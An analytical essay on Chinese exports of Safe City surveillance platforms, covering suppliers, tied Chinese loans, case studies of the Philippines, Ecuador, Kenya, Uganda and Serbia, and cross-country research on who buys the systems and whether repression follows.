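# Chinese Exports of AI Surveillance Systems: Safe City Projects and the Digital Silk Road

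## What a Safe City system is, who sells it and who pays for it

A Safe City platform is a public-security system that connects street cameras, recognition software and police databases to a command centre, where police or emergency staff watch live video, search stored data and send out patrols. "Safe City" is a product name of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa* (Gagliardone, 2020) notes that Huawei's Chinese rival ZTE sells similar systems as "Smart City" projects. Huawei's term has nevertheless become the general name for these systems.

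Chinese firms have sold Safe City systems to foreign governments since about 2008. In May 2019, Adam Schiff, then chairman of the House intelligence committee, warned in the US Congress that this trade gives other countries the tools to copy Beijing's model of social and political control. Critics usually shorten the charge to say that China "exports digital authoritarianism". Much of the argument depends on what a buyer receives and who pays for it.

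The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traces the safe city model (*ping'an chengshi* in Chinese) to the Golden Shield Project, a programme begun in the late 1990s to link the databases of China's police.

### Following the data

Safe Philippines, a 12,000-camera system that the Philippine government ordered in 2018, is a useful example because its tender listed the parts. The list was collected by BRI Monitor, which grades Chinese-backed projects on transparency. Cameras at up to 3,500 outdoor sites, 3,000 in Metro Manila and 500 in Davao City, would send video over a network to a command centre in each city. A separate 4G radio system would carry messages for police and emergency crews. The plan also included a national command centre over the two city centres, with a backup at Clark, north of Manila. The tender also asked for emergency buttons, disaster alerts and a module for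 protecting VIPs and major events.

Software in the camera or on a server turns the video into searchable data. Number-plate recognition converts the plate to text. Face recognition converts a face to a string of numbers and measures how close it is to the strings stored for known people. A close enough match raises an alert on the operators' screens. Behaviour that the software classes as unusual can also raise an alert. Hillman gives the example of wandering near a restricted area in *Techno-Authoritarianism*, his 2021 testimony to a US congressional commission.

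Recognition software identifies faces and number plates by matching them against stored records, so a camera that isn't linked to a database can record a person but not identify them. In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, the political scientist Greitens (2020) centres her definition on data integration. The platform gathers and analyses criminal records, other government databases, camera feeds and the output of recognition software, and supports one or more command centres. A police force with thin or badly kept records will therefore get little from face recognition, however many cameras it buys.

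The definition also separates Safe City platforms from related products. Greitens does not count a city as a platform user if it has only bought Hikvision cameras, which is sensible because Hikvision sells almost everywhere. Telecom networks are also separate, although Huawei builds those too and, according to an estimate cited by Hillman, supplied about 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks. A phone network may carry a platform's video, but its purpose is to serve subscribers, and a country can have a Huawei network without any Safe City project. Phone spyware infects a chosen person's handset and copies messages from it, whereas a Safe City platform records whoever walks or drives past. *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (Roberts et al., 2023) distinguishes "safe city" technology for public spaces from internet interception, mobile interception, social media surveillance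 and biometric identification. These categories overlap somewhat in practice, since Huawei has offered social media monitoring under the Safe City label.

### The suppliers

Huawei is the largest supplier of complete platforms. Its brochures use the military abbreviation C4ISR (command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) but replace "computers" with "cloud". *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a 2019 study by Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes a Huawei presentation about an unnamed "XX Safe City" where violent crime fell 15 percent, emergency response time dropped from 10 minutes to 4.5, and citizen satisfaction rose from 60.2 to 98.3 percent. Nobody can check these figures because they come with no place, date or source.

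Hikvision and Dahua entered the business as camera makers. HotAir's *China's American surveillance state* (2021), a reposted book excerpt, credits Hikvision with nearly a quarter of the world's surveillance cameras in 2019, sales in more than 150 countries, and factories able to make 260,000 cameras a day, or roughly 95 million a year. In 2021 Hillman ranked Hikvision and Huawei as China's leading providers worldwide, followed by Dahua and ZTE. The production figures date from 2019, when Washington first put Hikvision and Dahua under export restrictions, so they don't reflect the effects of those restrictions.

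ZTE sells platforms as well as networks. By 2019 it had systems in 160 cities in 45 countries, according to Energy Skeptic's *Book review of "Surveillance State"*, which is a weak source because it consists of a blogger's notes. China National Electronics Import and Export Corporation (CEIEC) is a state-owned exporter under China Electronics Corporation that concentrates on defence electronics. It has built large public-security systems in several Latin American countries. The United States had sanctioned it over weapons proliferation before surveillance became the issue.

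A single project often involves several of these firms. One provides the core platform, and others add cameras, extensions or subcomponents. Greitens also mentions reports of cities that combine Chinese and Western technology in different layers. Huawei and ZTE build networks and data centres, Hikvision and Dahua build cameras, and a local operator may own the lines connecting them. Greitens found no systematic data on which company supplies which layer in which city, so a phrase like "a Huawei system" may describe little more than the command centre.

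### The Digital Silk Road

Many accounts place this trade within the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure building abroad. The Digital Silk Road covers telecom networks, undersea cables, data centres, satellites and city surveillance. The term dates from 2015 and was originally "Information Silk Road". Hillman told Chater (2021), in *Jonathan Hillman on the Digital Silk Road's Increasing Importance*, that there are no set criteria for certifying a project as part of it. Observers can therefore count almost any foreign sale by a Chinese technology company, including sales made before the term existed, which makes it harder to read the trade as a state plan.

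The best-known strategic account is Hillman's 2021 book *The Digital Silk Road*, on which his congressional testimony drew. It begins with Western mistakes. In the 1980s and 1990s, foreign manufacturers gave know-how to Chinese partners in exchange for access to the Chinese market, and American companies then neglected poorer and rural customers abroad. Chinese firms sold to those customers, pricing network equipment 20 to 30 percent below their competitors. Beijing, he argues, is reducing its own reliance on foreign technology while the rest of the world comes to rely on China's. China would gain both commercially and in power, since a country that runs other countries' networks could gather intelligence from them or switch them off in a crisis.

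On surveillance, Hillman argues more narrowly that only China has companies that compete at every step, from making the camera to training the recognition software and running the analysis. Government subsidies help them sell cheaply abroad, and an offer that comes with a loan can make a mayor think the system will pay for itself. The companies will also sell to nearly anyone. When Hillman took one of Hikvision's training courses for installers, he found instructions on how to see more and see better, but no reminder to check local regulations. He considers this a long-term commercial weakness, along with broken cameras and crime figures that rose after installation, and he does not think Chinese dominance is assured. He also does not fully accept the description of these sales as exported authoritarianism. He told the commission that telecommunications systems are tools whose effects depend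 on local conditions.

Reviewers disagree about the Digital Silk Road as a whole. Hudson, in the US defence journal *PRISM*, sees it as a bid for global hegemony. Table.Media's *Book Review* (2021) praises the detail but finds the idea of a digital Silk Road often vague. The second judgement seems fairer on surveillance, because Hillman's figures on dependence come mostly from phone networks, cables and satellites. For city cameras he has incidents, such as hidden hardware in cameras on Pakistani streets, and the CSIS study's suggestion that high replacement costs may lock buyers in, which is plausible but still a forecast.

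### Tied loans and the Philippine case

The Chinese state is most visibly involved through finance. CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* describes tied loans as Beijing's usual model for such projects, meaning that Chinese state banks lend the money on the condition that the borrower spends it on Chinese suppliers. Hillman mentions that the Chinese government has also sometimes paid for container-sized Huawei data centres with grants.

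The Safe Philippines project shows how Chinese financing is tied to Chinese contractors. In October 2016 the Philippine government signed a memorandum on financing with China Eximbank, the state bank that finances Chinese exports. The interior department then ran a tender, but the agreement between the two governments limited it to three bidders recommended by Beijing. According to the interior secretary, Eduardo Año, as reported by BusinessMirror, the bids committee disqualified Huawei and China Machinery Engineering Corporation, which left China International Telecommunication Construction Corporation (CITCC), a state-owned builder. CITCC signed a $396.8 million contract on 19 November 2018, the month of Xi Jinping's state visit. Huawei stayed in the project as equipment supplier.

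China Eximbank was to lend 19.11 billion of the project's 20.31 billion pesos, or 94 percent, and the Philippine budget would cover the rest. The project aimed to cut crime by 15 percent and make police response times 25 percent faster. It quickly met opposition. In a statement published by the Senate of the Philippines, Senator Ralph Recto accepted that the country needed an emergency response system but called this one a tied loan and a "donor-driven expenditure", approved hastily and without independent appraisal. Senators also feared espionage through Huawei's equipment, and Año replied that only Filipinos would run the system. In January 2019, the Senate added provisions to its version of the budget that would stop payment, according to Inquirer's *Senate blocks funds for China CCTV project* (2019).

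The two sides finally signed the loan on 17 June 2021, for less than planned. AidData's *China Eximbank provides $257.9 million preferential buyer's credit*, whose title transposes two digits, records $275.9 million, about 70 percent of the contract price. The loan was cheap, at 2 percent interest over 20 years with no repayment of principal for the first seven. When they signed, the project covered 16 local governments, and the Philippines could raise the loan to $337.3 million, or 85 percent of the contract price, by adding Davao City and Makati.

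In May 2022, weeks before President Duterte left office, the Philippine interior department dropped the Safe Philippines project. *DILG scraps P20 billion Safe Philippine project* (Tupas, 2022) quotes the undersecretary Epimaco Densing as saying that the funding had come too late for the outgoing administration to carry out the work. Densing still recommended the project to the incoming government of Ferdinand Marcos Jr. AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese lending, could not establish whether anyone had cancelled the loan and continued to list it as in implementation. Beijing had offered easy terms and chosen the bidders, but the sale still failed because of delay and domestic politics. The case is evidence against simpler accounts that explain these exports by China's push to sell.

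### What eleven African governments bought

The most recent cross-country evidence on spending comes from the Institute of Development Studies' *Smart city surveillance in Africa* (2026), in which researchers from the African Digital Rights Network examined Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) reports that these governments had together spent at least $2 billion on face recognition and car tracking. Nigeria spent the most, over $470 million, followed by Mauritius with $456 million and Kenya with $219 million. Mauritius, which has about 1.3 million people, spent roughly $350 per inhabitant, while Nigeria spent about $2.

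Nyabiage reports in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei* that Chinese companies supplied equipment in all 11 countries. South Korean, Israeli and American firms sell there too, but the researchers say China supplied and financed the vast majority of the large systems. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives their example of a typical package, in which China Eximbank offers a soft loan of, say, $250 million on condition that the borrower buys cameras from Hikvision and a command centre from Huawei or ZTE.

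The $2 billion almost certainly understates spending, because the researchers found no figures for two of the 11 countries and only incomplete accounts for the other nine, and governments often keep such spending secret. But it may overstate how much working surveillance the countries got. Nigeria's $470 million, nearly a quarter of the total, appears to have gone to a system that barely existed for years. TechAfrica News (2026) links the money to the National Public Security Communication System, which ZTE contracted to build in 2010. AidData lists a China Eximbank loan of $399.5 million for it, 85 percent of the price, at 2.5 percent interest over 20 years. Fortune (2016) found that the system had come to "next to nothing" six years after the contract.

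The researchers also found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime, and they conclude that governments frequently use them against opponents and activists where the law is weak. The examples in Inter Press Service's account vary in strength. In Zimbabwe, government critics fear that the police use face recognition against them, but their fear does not establish that the police do so. In Mozambique, the cameras stand where the political opposition is concentrated. This suggests political targeting, but if those places are also the big cities, any police force would have put its first cameras there.

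### Why the counts of buyers differ

Estimates of how many countries have bought Chinese Safe City platforms range from about 50 to over 100. Three figures recur in the literature, all based on data that ends in 2018 or 2019.

| Source | What it counts | Sellers covered | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Agreements, including memoranda, found in open sources up to September 2019 | Huawei | 52 |
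| Greitens | Policing platforms adopted, 2008 to 2019 | All Chinese firms | At least 80 |
| Huawei's 2018 annual report | Places that its Safe City products "serve" | Huawei | More than 100 "countries and regions" |

Greitens uses a stricter definition than CSIS, excluding standalone cameras, but counts more countries because she includes every Chinese seller and searched in four languages, while CSIS searched in two. Along with its country count, Huawei claimed 700 cities, but it has an obvious interest in reporting a large number and declined to give Greitens the list of countries. She suspects the true number is between Huawei's claim and the lower counts by Western think tanks.

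CSIS gives the most explicit definition of what it counts. An agreement can be a contract, a memorandum of understanding or another form of collaboration. It qualifies if it refers to building a Safe City or includes at least one of the public-safety products on Huawei's list, such as a command centre, cameras, face or number-plate recognition, crowd monitoring or social media monitoring. The partner may be a national government, a city or a private company, and the area may be a whole country or one commercial development. Public Wi-Fi and traffic projects count only if they include a security product. Hillman and McCalpin found 73 agreements that fit this definition, counting a signed memorandum that produced no project the same as a working national system.

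Based on Freedom House ratings averaged over 2009 to 2018, 44 percent of the agreements were in "partly free" countries and 27 percent in "not free" ones, which together make up the 71 percent that CSIS describes as non-liberal. Freedom House rated about 30 percent of the world's countries partly free and 26 percent not free for 2018, so partly free countries were overrepresented, while not free countries appeared about as often as their number would predict. Asia accounted for 37 percent of the agreements and sub-Saharan Africa for 22 percent. Lower-middle-income countries accounted for 42 percent and upper-middle-income countries for 29 percent, also 71 percent in total, and Hillman and McCalpin judged income to be about as strong a predictor of adoption as political freedom.

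## What was installed in Ecuador, Kenya, Uganda and Serbia, and how it was used

Journalists, campaigners and regulators have investigated a few buyers, including Ecuador, Kenya, Uganda and Serbia. Their accounts provide some information that signed agreements do not, about whether the police use the systems and whom they watch with them. But the accounts often mix what the police did with what the equipment would let them do. The difference matters because police may use a camera that can recognise faces as an ordinary camera for years.

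### Ecuador

ECU-911 is Ecuador's national emergency network. People dial 911 for every kind of emergency, and street cameras from the Galápagos to the Amazon send video to the network's control centres. CEIEC began building it in May 2011, with Huawei as the other main supplier. According to *ECU911 System in Ecuador*, a page on the Chinese government's Belt and Road Portal, the network has 16 control centres and sends out help within three minutes in more than 87 percent of cases. The response times come from the seller's own government, but the European Emergency Number Association certified the network in 2016.

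Ecuador bought its ECU-911 system with a $240 million Chinese loan backed by oil exports. According to Autonomía Digital's *The Impact of China’s Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026), the country had defaulted in 2008 and lost access to its usual lenders, and Chinese banks then offered it tied loans. There was no open competition over the design.

The government said the police received the camera footage and reviewed it by eye. *Made in China, Exported to the World* (Mozur, Kessel and Chan, 2019), published in the New York Times that April, reported that the footage also went to Senain, the domestic intelligence agency, which had a long record of following and intimidating President Rafael Correa's political opponents during his presidency. *In a Secret Bunker in the Andes* (Kessel, 2019) describes how part of the discovery happened by accident. While preparing to film an interview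 with an intelligence chief in the agency's bunker, Kessel turned what he thought was a dimmer switch, revealing that a wall was a window. He writes that what he saw through it gave him the breakthrough in the story.

The agency's access to the video is therefore well established, but there is less evidence of what it did with it. The best-known case is that of Mario Pazmiño, a retired colonel and former intelligence officer who had criticised Correa. According to Ecuador Times' *Espionage to detractors of the correismo was forged from the Ecu 911* (2019), in 2013 an ECU-911 camera near his home pointed at the second floor of his building, in a neighbourhood without a crime problem. Crime prevention is an unlikely reason for that position, but the position alone doesn't show who was watching or how often.

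The Times reporters also found that ECU-911 had too few cameras, and too few people watching them, to do its official job, according to TechNode's *China faces criticism for surveillance systems sold to Ecuador* (2019). The same shortage would have hampered mass surveillance, but not the surveillance of a single person such as the colonel. Venezuela, Bolivia and Angola still bought copies of the system. Face recognition was only planned in 2019, according to UNAM's *Hecho en China y exportado a Ecuador*, although the system could already track mobile phones. Huawei replied that it was not responsible for how governments use its technology.

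By then Correa had left office, and his successor, Lenín Moreno, had announced the closure of Senain. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018* counted this among the year's improvements, but the government immediately began planning a replacement agency. The law still did not specify who could watch the cameras. About three years after the Times report, Global Voices described a study by the campaign group Access Now that still found no legal framework for surveillance in Ecuador and great secrecy about purchases of face recognition. In 2026, Autonomía Digital also criticises Ecuador's dependence on foreign suppliers, describing closed protocols, conditional maintenance and a network the country can barely run without them.

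### Kenya and the 46 percent

Huawei installed its Kenyan system in Nairobi and Mombasa in 2014 with Safaricom, the country's leading mobile operator. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa*, published by the Washington privacy group EPIC, lists 1,800 high-definition cameras and 200 traffic cameras in Nairobi. A national command centre supported more than 9,000 officers and 195 police stations.

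The stated purpose of Kenya's system was to deal with crime, traffic accidents and terrorism. Huawei's case study for prospective customers, *Safaricom*, makes a reasonable case that the police needed a better network, since their old radios carried voice and short messages but no video. The new system combined emergency call handling, broadband radio, cameras and number-plate recognition, according to TechArena (2016), and the police used it to manage Pope Francis's visit in November 2015. IT-Online reported that the phone company Safaricom was to operate the system for five years and then hand it over.

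A central claim in Huawei's sales pitch is that crime fell by 46 percent from 2014 to 2015 in the parts of Kenya that its system covered. Huawei made the claim in a press release for a Safe City summit and attributed the figure to the Kenyan police's annual report. Safaricom's head of special projects also cited it, along with a 14 percent rise in foreign visitors.

Hillman and McCalpin at CSIS compared the claim with published police figures. The police reported a smaller fall in Nairobi in 2015 than claimed, and a slight rise in Mombasa. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation. The Africa-China Reporting Project found the same reversal in data from the national statistics bureau, which counted 7,434 crimes in the city that year.

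Huawei's 46 percent and the police figures could both be right if Huawei's number refers only to the streets near the cameras. The rest of Nairobi would then have done much worse than those streets, perhaps because some crime moved there. Nobody can test this without separate counts for the camera areas. The police figures don't prove that the cameras failed, because reported crime also goes up when more people call the police, and a new emergency call centre might well encourage them to.

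A rigorous evaluation would compare districts with cameras to similar districts without them, before and after 2014. No such study of Nairobi or Mombasa appears to exist, and EPIC attributes the uncertainty about benefits to a lack of data. Kenya's draft budget policy statement for 2019 still proposed extending the system to Kisumu, Nakuru and Eldoret. Officials were relying on a result that their own police statistics did not support.

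The debate over Nairobi's cameras has mostly been about whether they work. As far as is publicly known, the Kenyan police have not made any admission like that of the Ugandan police.

### Uganda: cameras and phones

Uganda's project began with a promise of 20 cameras for Kampala. By August 2019 it had grown into a $126 million system from Huawei, according to Reuters' *Uganda's cash-strapped cops spend $126 million on CCTV from Huawei* (2019). The police said it would reduce violent crime. President Yoweri Museveni called the cameras "eyes, ears and a nose" against street crime, according to CBS News' *Chinese facial recognition tech installed in nations vulnerable to abuse*.

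The installation in Kampala was soon about 85 percent complete. Techpoint Africa's *Uganda installs CCTV* counted some 2,500 cameras there, and Museveni listed 83 monitoring centres with 522 operators when he opened the first phase. Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda* describes a second phase, in towns outside the capital, with 107 more monitoring centres but only 20 cameras with face recognition. The police chief, Martin Ochola, told Museveni that the force planned to link the cameras to tax, national identity and immigration records. That plan probably matters more than the number of cameras, because a national identity register would let the police identify people with no criminal record.

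Uganda's government, unlike the other three, said openly that it was using face recognition. A police spokesman quoted by BusinessDay said it was already part of policing. Ingrid Turinawe of the opposition Forum for Democratic Change called the project "a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us" in a Reuters report reprinted by APA.

Part of this 2019 prediction came true by 2020, when the police confirmed that they had used the cameras, face recognition and number-plate recognition to find and arrest alleged protesters in the run-up to the 2021 elections, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda rights concerns over license plate tracking* (2023). Human Rights Watch also documented arbitrary arrests and unlawful detention of people accused by the authorities of protesting in the same period. Of the four countries, Uganda offers the clearest evidence that police used a Huawei camera platform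 against a political movement, because the evidence comes from the police themselves. The police statement doesn't show how many of the arrests depended on recognition software and how many the police would have made anyway with informers and ordinary video. Some of those arrested may also have committed violence, and the police would call finding them a normal use of cameras.

In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees in Kampala had helped the police gain access to the private communications of Bobi Wine, the musician and member of parliament who had become Museveni's strongest challenger. Huawei denied it. The allegation concerned Wine's phone communications, not the street cameras, though the two are often confused. If true, it is more damaging to Huawei than anything in the record on the cameras, because the company's own staff would have taken part in political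 surveillance, whereas with the cameras Huawei can say that it only sold the equipment. The Journal did not find that Huawei's executives in China had known of the help or approved it, so the report is weak evidence that Beijing directs such work.

### Serbia

Serbia's project goes back to 2014, when a driver hit and killed a young man in Belgrade and fled to China. Serbian police sent photographs of the suspect to their Chinese counterparts, who found him within three days with the help of face recognition. The speed impressed Serbian officials, according to a 2022 investigation by RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster. According to SHARE Foundation's *New surveillance cameras in Belgrade*, the interior ministry said it had signed a memorandum with Huawei in 2014 and a "strategic partnership" in 2017.

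In 2019 Serbia's interior minister, Nebojša Stefanović, announced that cameras with face recognition would cover every street around Belgrade's Republic Square. The ministry had bought about 8,000 cameras for the whole country, which it said were for catching criminals and terrorists. It has kept the price and the locations secret on grounds of national security. Huawei had published a case study five months before the announcement, describing more than 100 cameras at 60 sites in Belgrade, but took it down after activists drew attention to it.

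The SHARE Foundation, a digital rights group in Belgrade, led the opposition. It asked residents to photograph cameras and mapped about 2,000. It also used Serbia's data protection law, which follows the European Union's and required the ministry to assess the risks to people's privacy. SHARE Foundation's *Unlawful video surveillance with face recognition in Belgrade* reports that SHARE and two other organisations found the ministry's assessment inadequate, and that the data protection commissioner, an independent official, agreed. The ministry rewrote the assessment twice and failed both times, according to CEPA's *A Disturbing Marriage*.

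The commissioner, Milan Marinović, objected mainly to the database behind the cameras. Serbian police hold records of wanted and missing people, but the state also holds identity-card and passport photographs of everyone else. Marinović told RFE/RL that the ministry had not shown how it would limit searches to wanted and missing people. Without that limit, the software could identify anyone who walked past.

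In September 2021 the Serbian government published a police bill that would have allowed biometric mass surveillance, then withdrew it after two days of protest from Serbian groups and members of the European Parliament. It published a second bill in December 2022 and abandoned that one too. Bojan Elek of the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy dismissed the second bill as a reworking of the first in Biometric Update's *Serbian rights group warns of implications in biometric surveillance act*. According to Global Voices' *The future of mass surveillance in Serbia* (2023), the government maintained throughout that the ministry had installed cameras but had not acquired face-recognition software.

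After protests in late 2021 against a planned lithium mine, many Serbians suspected that the police had used face recognition. More than 1,000 demonstrators received fines for traffic offences, some by post although no officer had checked their papers, and photographs showed men in plain clothes filming the crowd with a Huawei handset. RFE/RL reviewed court records and police testimony and found no instance of face recognition. The police had orders to film the crowds and identify people afterwards. In one station, officers watched the footage and named those they knew. Others searched social media profiles, and some had quotas to fill. A researcher at Civic Initiatives, a legal group that analysed 254 of the cases, called this "low-tech facial recognition". The episode shows that the police were willing to identify demonstrators in large numbers and could do so without face recognition software.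 Huawei maintains that it only makes and sells the equipment and that responsibility lies with the user.

In March 2024 the ministry secretly bought an expansion of the Huawei radio network that links cameras, police handsets and command centres, with capacity for another 3,500 cameras. RFE/RL revealed the purchase in August 2025 from classified documents, according to Vreme's *Serbia is secretly expanding Chinese surveillance system despite EU warnings*. Huawei often gave steep discounts, according to European Values Center's *China’s Digital Footprint Expands Through Serbia*.

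By the time that purchase was disclosed, Serbia was in a much larger political crisis. A station canopy in Novi Sad collapsed on 1 November 2024, killing 16 people, and students led anti-corruption protests that spread across the country. Amnesty International (2026) accuses the authorities of responding with police violence, arbitrary arrests and unlawful surveillance. The *Digital Rights Violations Annual Report* by Uzelac (2025) for the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN) recorded 195 violations in the year to August 2025, more than 60 percent of them connected with the protests.

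Most of the violations that Uzelac describes involve tabloids publishing protesters' private details and photographs, and few involve street cameras. The tabloid Informer printed surveillance footage of the activist Nikola Ristić at Belgrade airport, which suggests that someone with official access leaked it, but it may not have come from the Safe City system. The strongest technical evidence concerns phones. BIRN and Amnesty International showed that the Serbian security agency had unlocked activists' phones with Israeli equipment and installed Serbian spyware on them. In 2026 the SHARE Foundation confirmed that advanced spyware had targeted at least 14 people, including members of the student movement.

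In June 2026 a report contradicted the ministry's claim that it has no recognition software. The Geopost's *Serbia copies Russia and Iran to track dissidents* (2026), an account of BIRN's reporting, cites an anonymous ministry source who said the ministry had installed two face-recognition programs, NeoFace Watch from the Japanese company NEC and FindFace from Russia's NtechLab, and that both were working. This is only one anonymous source, but there is some support for the claim, since the ministry's 2019 procurement plan listed an NEC system and an NtechLab founder named Serbia as a client in 2020. The ministry did not respond to questions. Despite its headline, the article describes no case of police tracking someone with either program. If the source is right, Serbia can search footage from its Chinese cameras with Japanese or Russian software, so a ban on Chinese recognition software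 alone would have made little difference.

### Courts, regulators and campaigners

Resistance was far more organised in Serbia than in the other three countries, and it had results. Two bills failed, and the latest draft police law omits biometrics. Judges threw out fines from the lithium protests because the police could not prove they had told people they were being filmed. Opponents of the cameras in Belgrade had a privacy statute, an independent commissioner to apply it, and a government that wanted to join the European Union. In Ecuador, foreign reporters revealed that the president's agency had watched the cameras, after he had left office. Ugandan police themselves announced that they had used face recognition against alleged protesters, which suggests they expected little trouble from courts or regulators. In Kenya, outsiders could check Huawei's crime figures against the statistics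 that the police publish.

Serbia's safeguards work better against legislation than against software purchases. Marinović could reject a risk assessment that the ministry sent him, but a regulator in his position can't easily find software that a ministry doesn't disclose. When he inspected the ministry after the lithium protests, he had to rely heavily on its own statements about which software it owned, and he concluded that it had not used face recognition. He may have been right, since nobody has published when the ministry installed the Japanese and Russian programs.

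Serbian local governments and public institutions also buy cameras outside the national debate. RFE/RL found that more than 40 towns and municipalities had put up Chinese-made cameras with money from local budgets, with little public information or consultation. Ana Toskić Cvetinović, director of the rights group Partners Serbia, told Uzelac that people can in principle complain to prosecutors, the courts or the commissioner, but that in politically sensitive cases institutions stall or do nothing. BIRN's reporters later sent 32 requests for information while tracing purchases of biometric cameras by schools, hospitals and prisons, and ten institutions never answered, according to Vreme's *BIRN pazi mreza masovnog nadzora snimaju te biometrijske kamere*.

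## Who drives the trade, and whether repression follows

The claim that China exports digital authoritarianism assumes that Beijing pushes the systems, that the buyers are autocracies, and that repression grows as a result. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a Chinese company may sell cameras to a dictator for the money, without any push from Beijing, and the cameras may change very little. Studies of single countries are a poor guide to whether the claim holds, because journalists and campaigners mostly investigate places where something seems to have gone wrong. Several researchers have therefore compared countries that bought the systems with countries that did not, across the world.

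### Push and pull

Push factors are causes of the trade on the supplier's side, such as Chinese foreign policy, subsidies or export credit. Pull factors are causes on the buyer's side, such as crime, low budgets or the wish to control opponents.

Feldstein (2019) made the best-known argument that Chinese supply drives the trade, in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He called China "a major driver of AI surveillance worldwide". He found that 75 of the 176 countries in his index used AI for surveillance, in the form of Safe City platforms, face recognition or data-driven policing. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50. Japan's NEC, the largest non-Chinese supplier, reached 14 countries, and American firms together reached 32. Feldstein argued that soft loans had brought the technology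 to countries that might not otherwise have obtained it, including Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan.

Most of these figures measure market share, which a company can also win with low prices. The overlap with the Belt and Road Initiative is more relevant to whether China is pushing these exports. Chinese firms supplied 36 of the initiative's 86 members (42 percent) and 27 of the other 90 countries (30 percent), assuming that all the members are in the index. The gap is modest and may partly reflect the appeal of Huawei's prices in poorer countries, many of which are members. The trade publication IPVM objected in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that the index also understates Hikvision's reach. If so, the Chinese share is larger than Feldstein thought, but selling nearly everywhere is weaker evidence of a strategy.

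Greitens answered the push account in 2020 with her dataset of adopting countries. She found that countries were more likely to adopt a platform if they were strategically important to China or had high crime. The level of democracy made little difference. France and Germany had such projects, as did Laos and Saudi Arabia. The decision-makers were often city and regional officials, who had urgent local problems and little responsibility for foreign policy. Huawei tailored its marketing to them, emphasising extremism in the Middle East, crime in Latin America, and data management and the environment in Europe.

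Buyers could also set conditions. In Malta, citizens objected to face recognition, and American officials warned that the data might end up in Beijing. The project's director then said that Huawei would not operate the equipment or have direct access to it, even for technical support.

Greitens's later work gives more weight to push. *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration* (Greitens 2025), testimony to a US congressional commission, cites a working paper with Edward Goldring which found that the strongest predictor of which countries have received Chinese surveillance technology is whether they have a strategic partnership with China, and at what level. These partnerships are diplomatic agreements that China ranks by closeness. The result is probably the best statistical evidence that Chinese foreign policy shapes the trade. It still can't completely separate push from pull,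 because both governments must agree to a partnership, and the partner may want one in order to get Chinese loans, investment or help for its police.

In the same testimony, Greitens described two kinds of buyers: authoritarian leaders who want help staying in power, and other governments that want to reduce violent crime, to which China can often offer quick, affordable help. She expects Beijing to export "the tools of authoritarianism" where this benefits the Communist Party, but not to impose a single model. Her examples of surveillance technology are broader than in 2020. They include Koryolink, a North Korean mobile phone network that Huawei helped to build, which would not have counted as a platform under her earlier definition.

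China's Ministry of Public Security also signs its own cooperation agreements with other countries. *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements* (Zhuang, Greitens and Waltz 2026) counts at least 205 of them, signed with 74 countries between 2006 and 2025. The true number is higher, since Chinese sources reported in 2023 that there were more than 400 law enforcement agreements with 110 countries. The ministry's most frequent partners are Vietnam, Cambodia, Myanmar and Russia. It has given police training to 138 countries.

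China's police diplomacy is a large state effort, but it is only loosely connected to camera sales. Of the 170 bilateral agreements, 69 mention transnational crime, 61 mention drugs and 57 mention terrorism. Building up the partner's police force appears in 52, and can include trade in equipment but also covers training and, in Europe, joint patrols to protect Chinese tourists. The United States is the ministry's fifth most frequent partner, and Britain, Spain and Switzerland have also signed agreements. Zhuang and colleagues also found that the ministry adapts its agreements to what each partner wants, so partners' demand shapes even these agreements to some extent.

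### Which governments buy

AI surveillance is common in democracies. In Feldstein's 2019 index, 51 percent of advanced democracies had AI surveillance from some supplier, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (2022) also counted slightly more democracies than autocracies among the users. Neither figure shows whether Chinese companies' customers differ from those of other suppliers.

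*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper revised in 2025, identifies 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, 250 with Chinese exporters and 215 with American ones. Beraja, Kao and two other economists started from the 1,300 sources behind Feldstein's index, then searched for deals by nearly 2,900 surveillance companies. They define surveillance AI as face recognition and related systems, and they include sales to private buyers because these buyers are often subcontractors for a government.

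They then limited the analysis to the 100 largest economies and divided them by score on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy. They classed countries scoring below 7 as autocracies and weak democracies, and the rest as mature democracies. Mature democracies averaged 18.2 import deals across all suppliers, compared with 8.5 for the other group. But they averaged fewer deals with Chinese suppliers, at 1.6 compared with 2.2.

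Larger economies buy more of everything, so Beraja and colleagues adjusted for each importer's GDP and its distance from China. They also used China's other frontier exports, such as robotics and genomic products, as a baseline. For each technology they recorded whether China sold any of it to a given country. The regime bias is a difference between two gaps:

(surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies − surveillance AI to mature democracies) − (the same gap for other frontier technologies) = 0.222

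China is 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after subtracting the same difference for its other frontier exports. The difference for those other exports is close to zero (−0.4 points), so nearly all of the bias comes from surveillance AI. The standard error is 10.3 points and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 42 points, so there is a bias, but its size is very uncertain. The American figure is −1.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

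Refusals by American companies to sell to autocracies don't explain the contrast. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) have announced some kind of ban, the first in 2018, but American exports leaned even more towards mature democracies before then.

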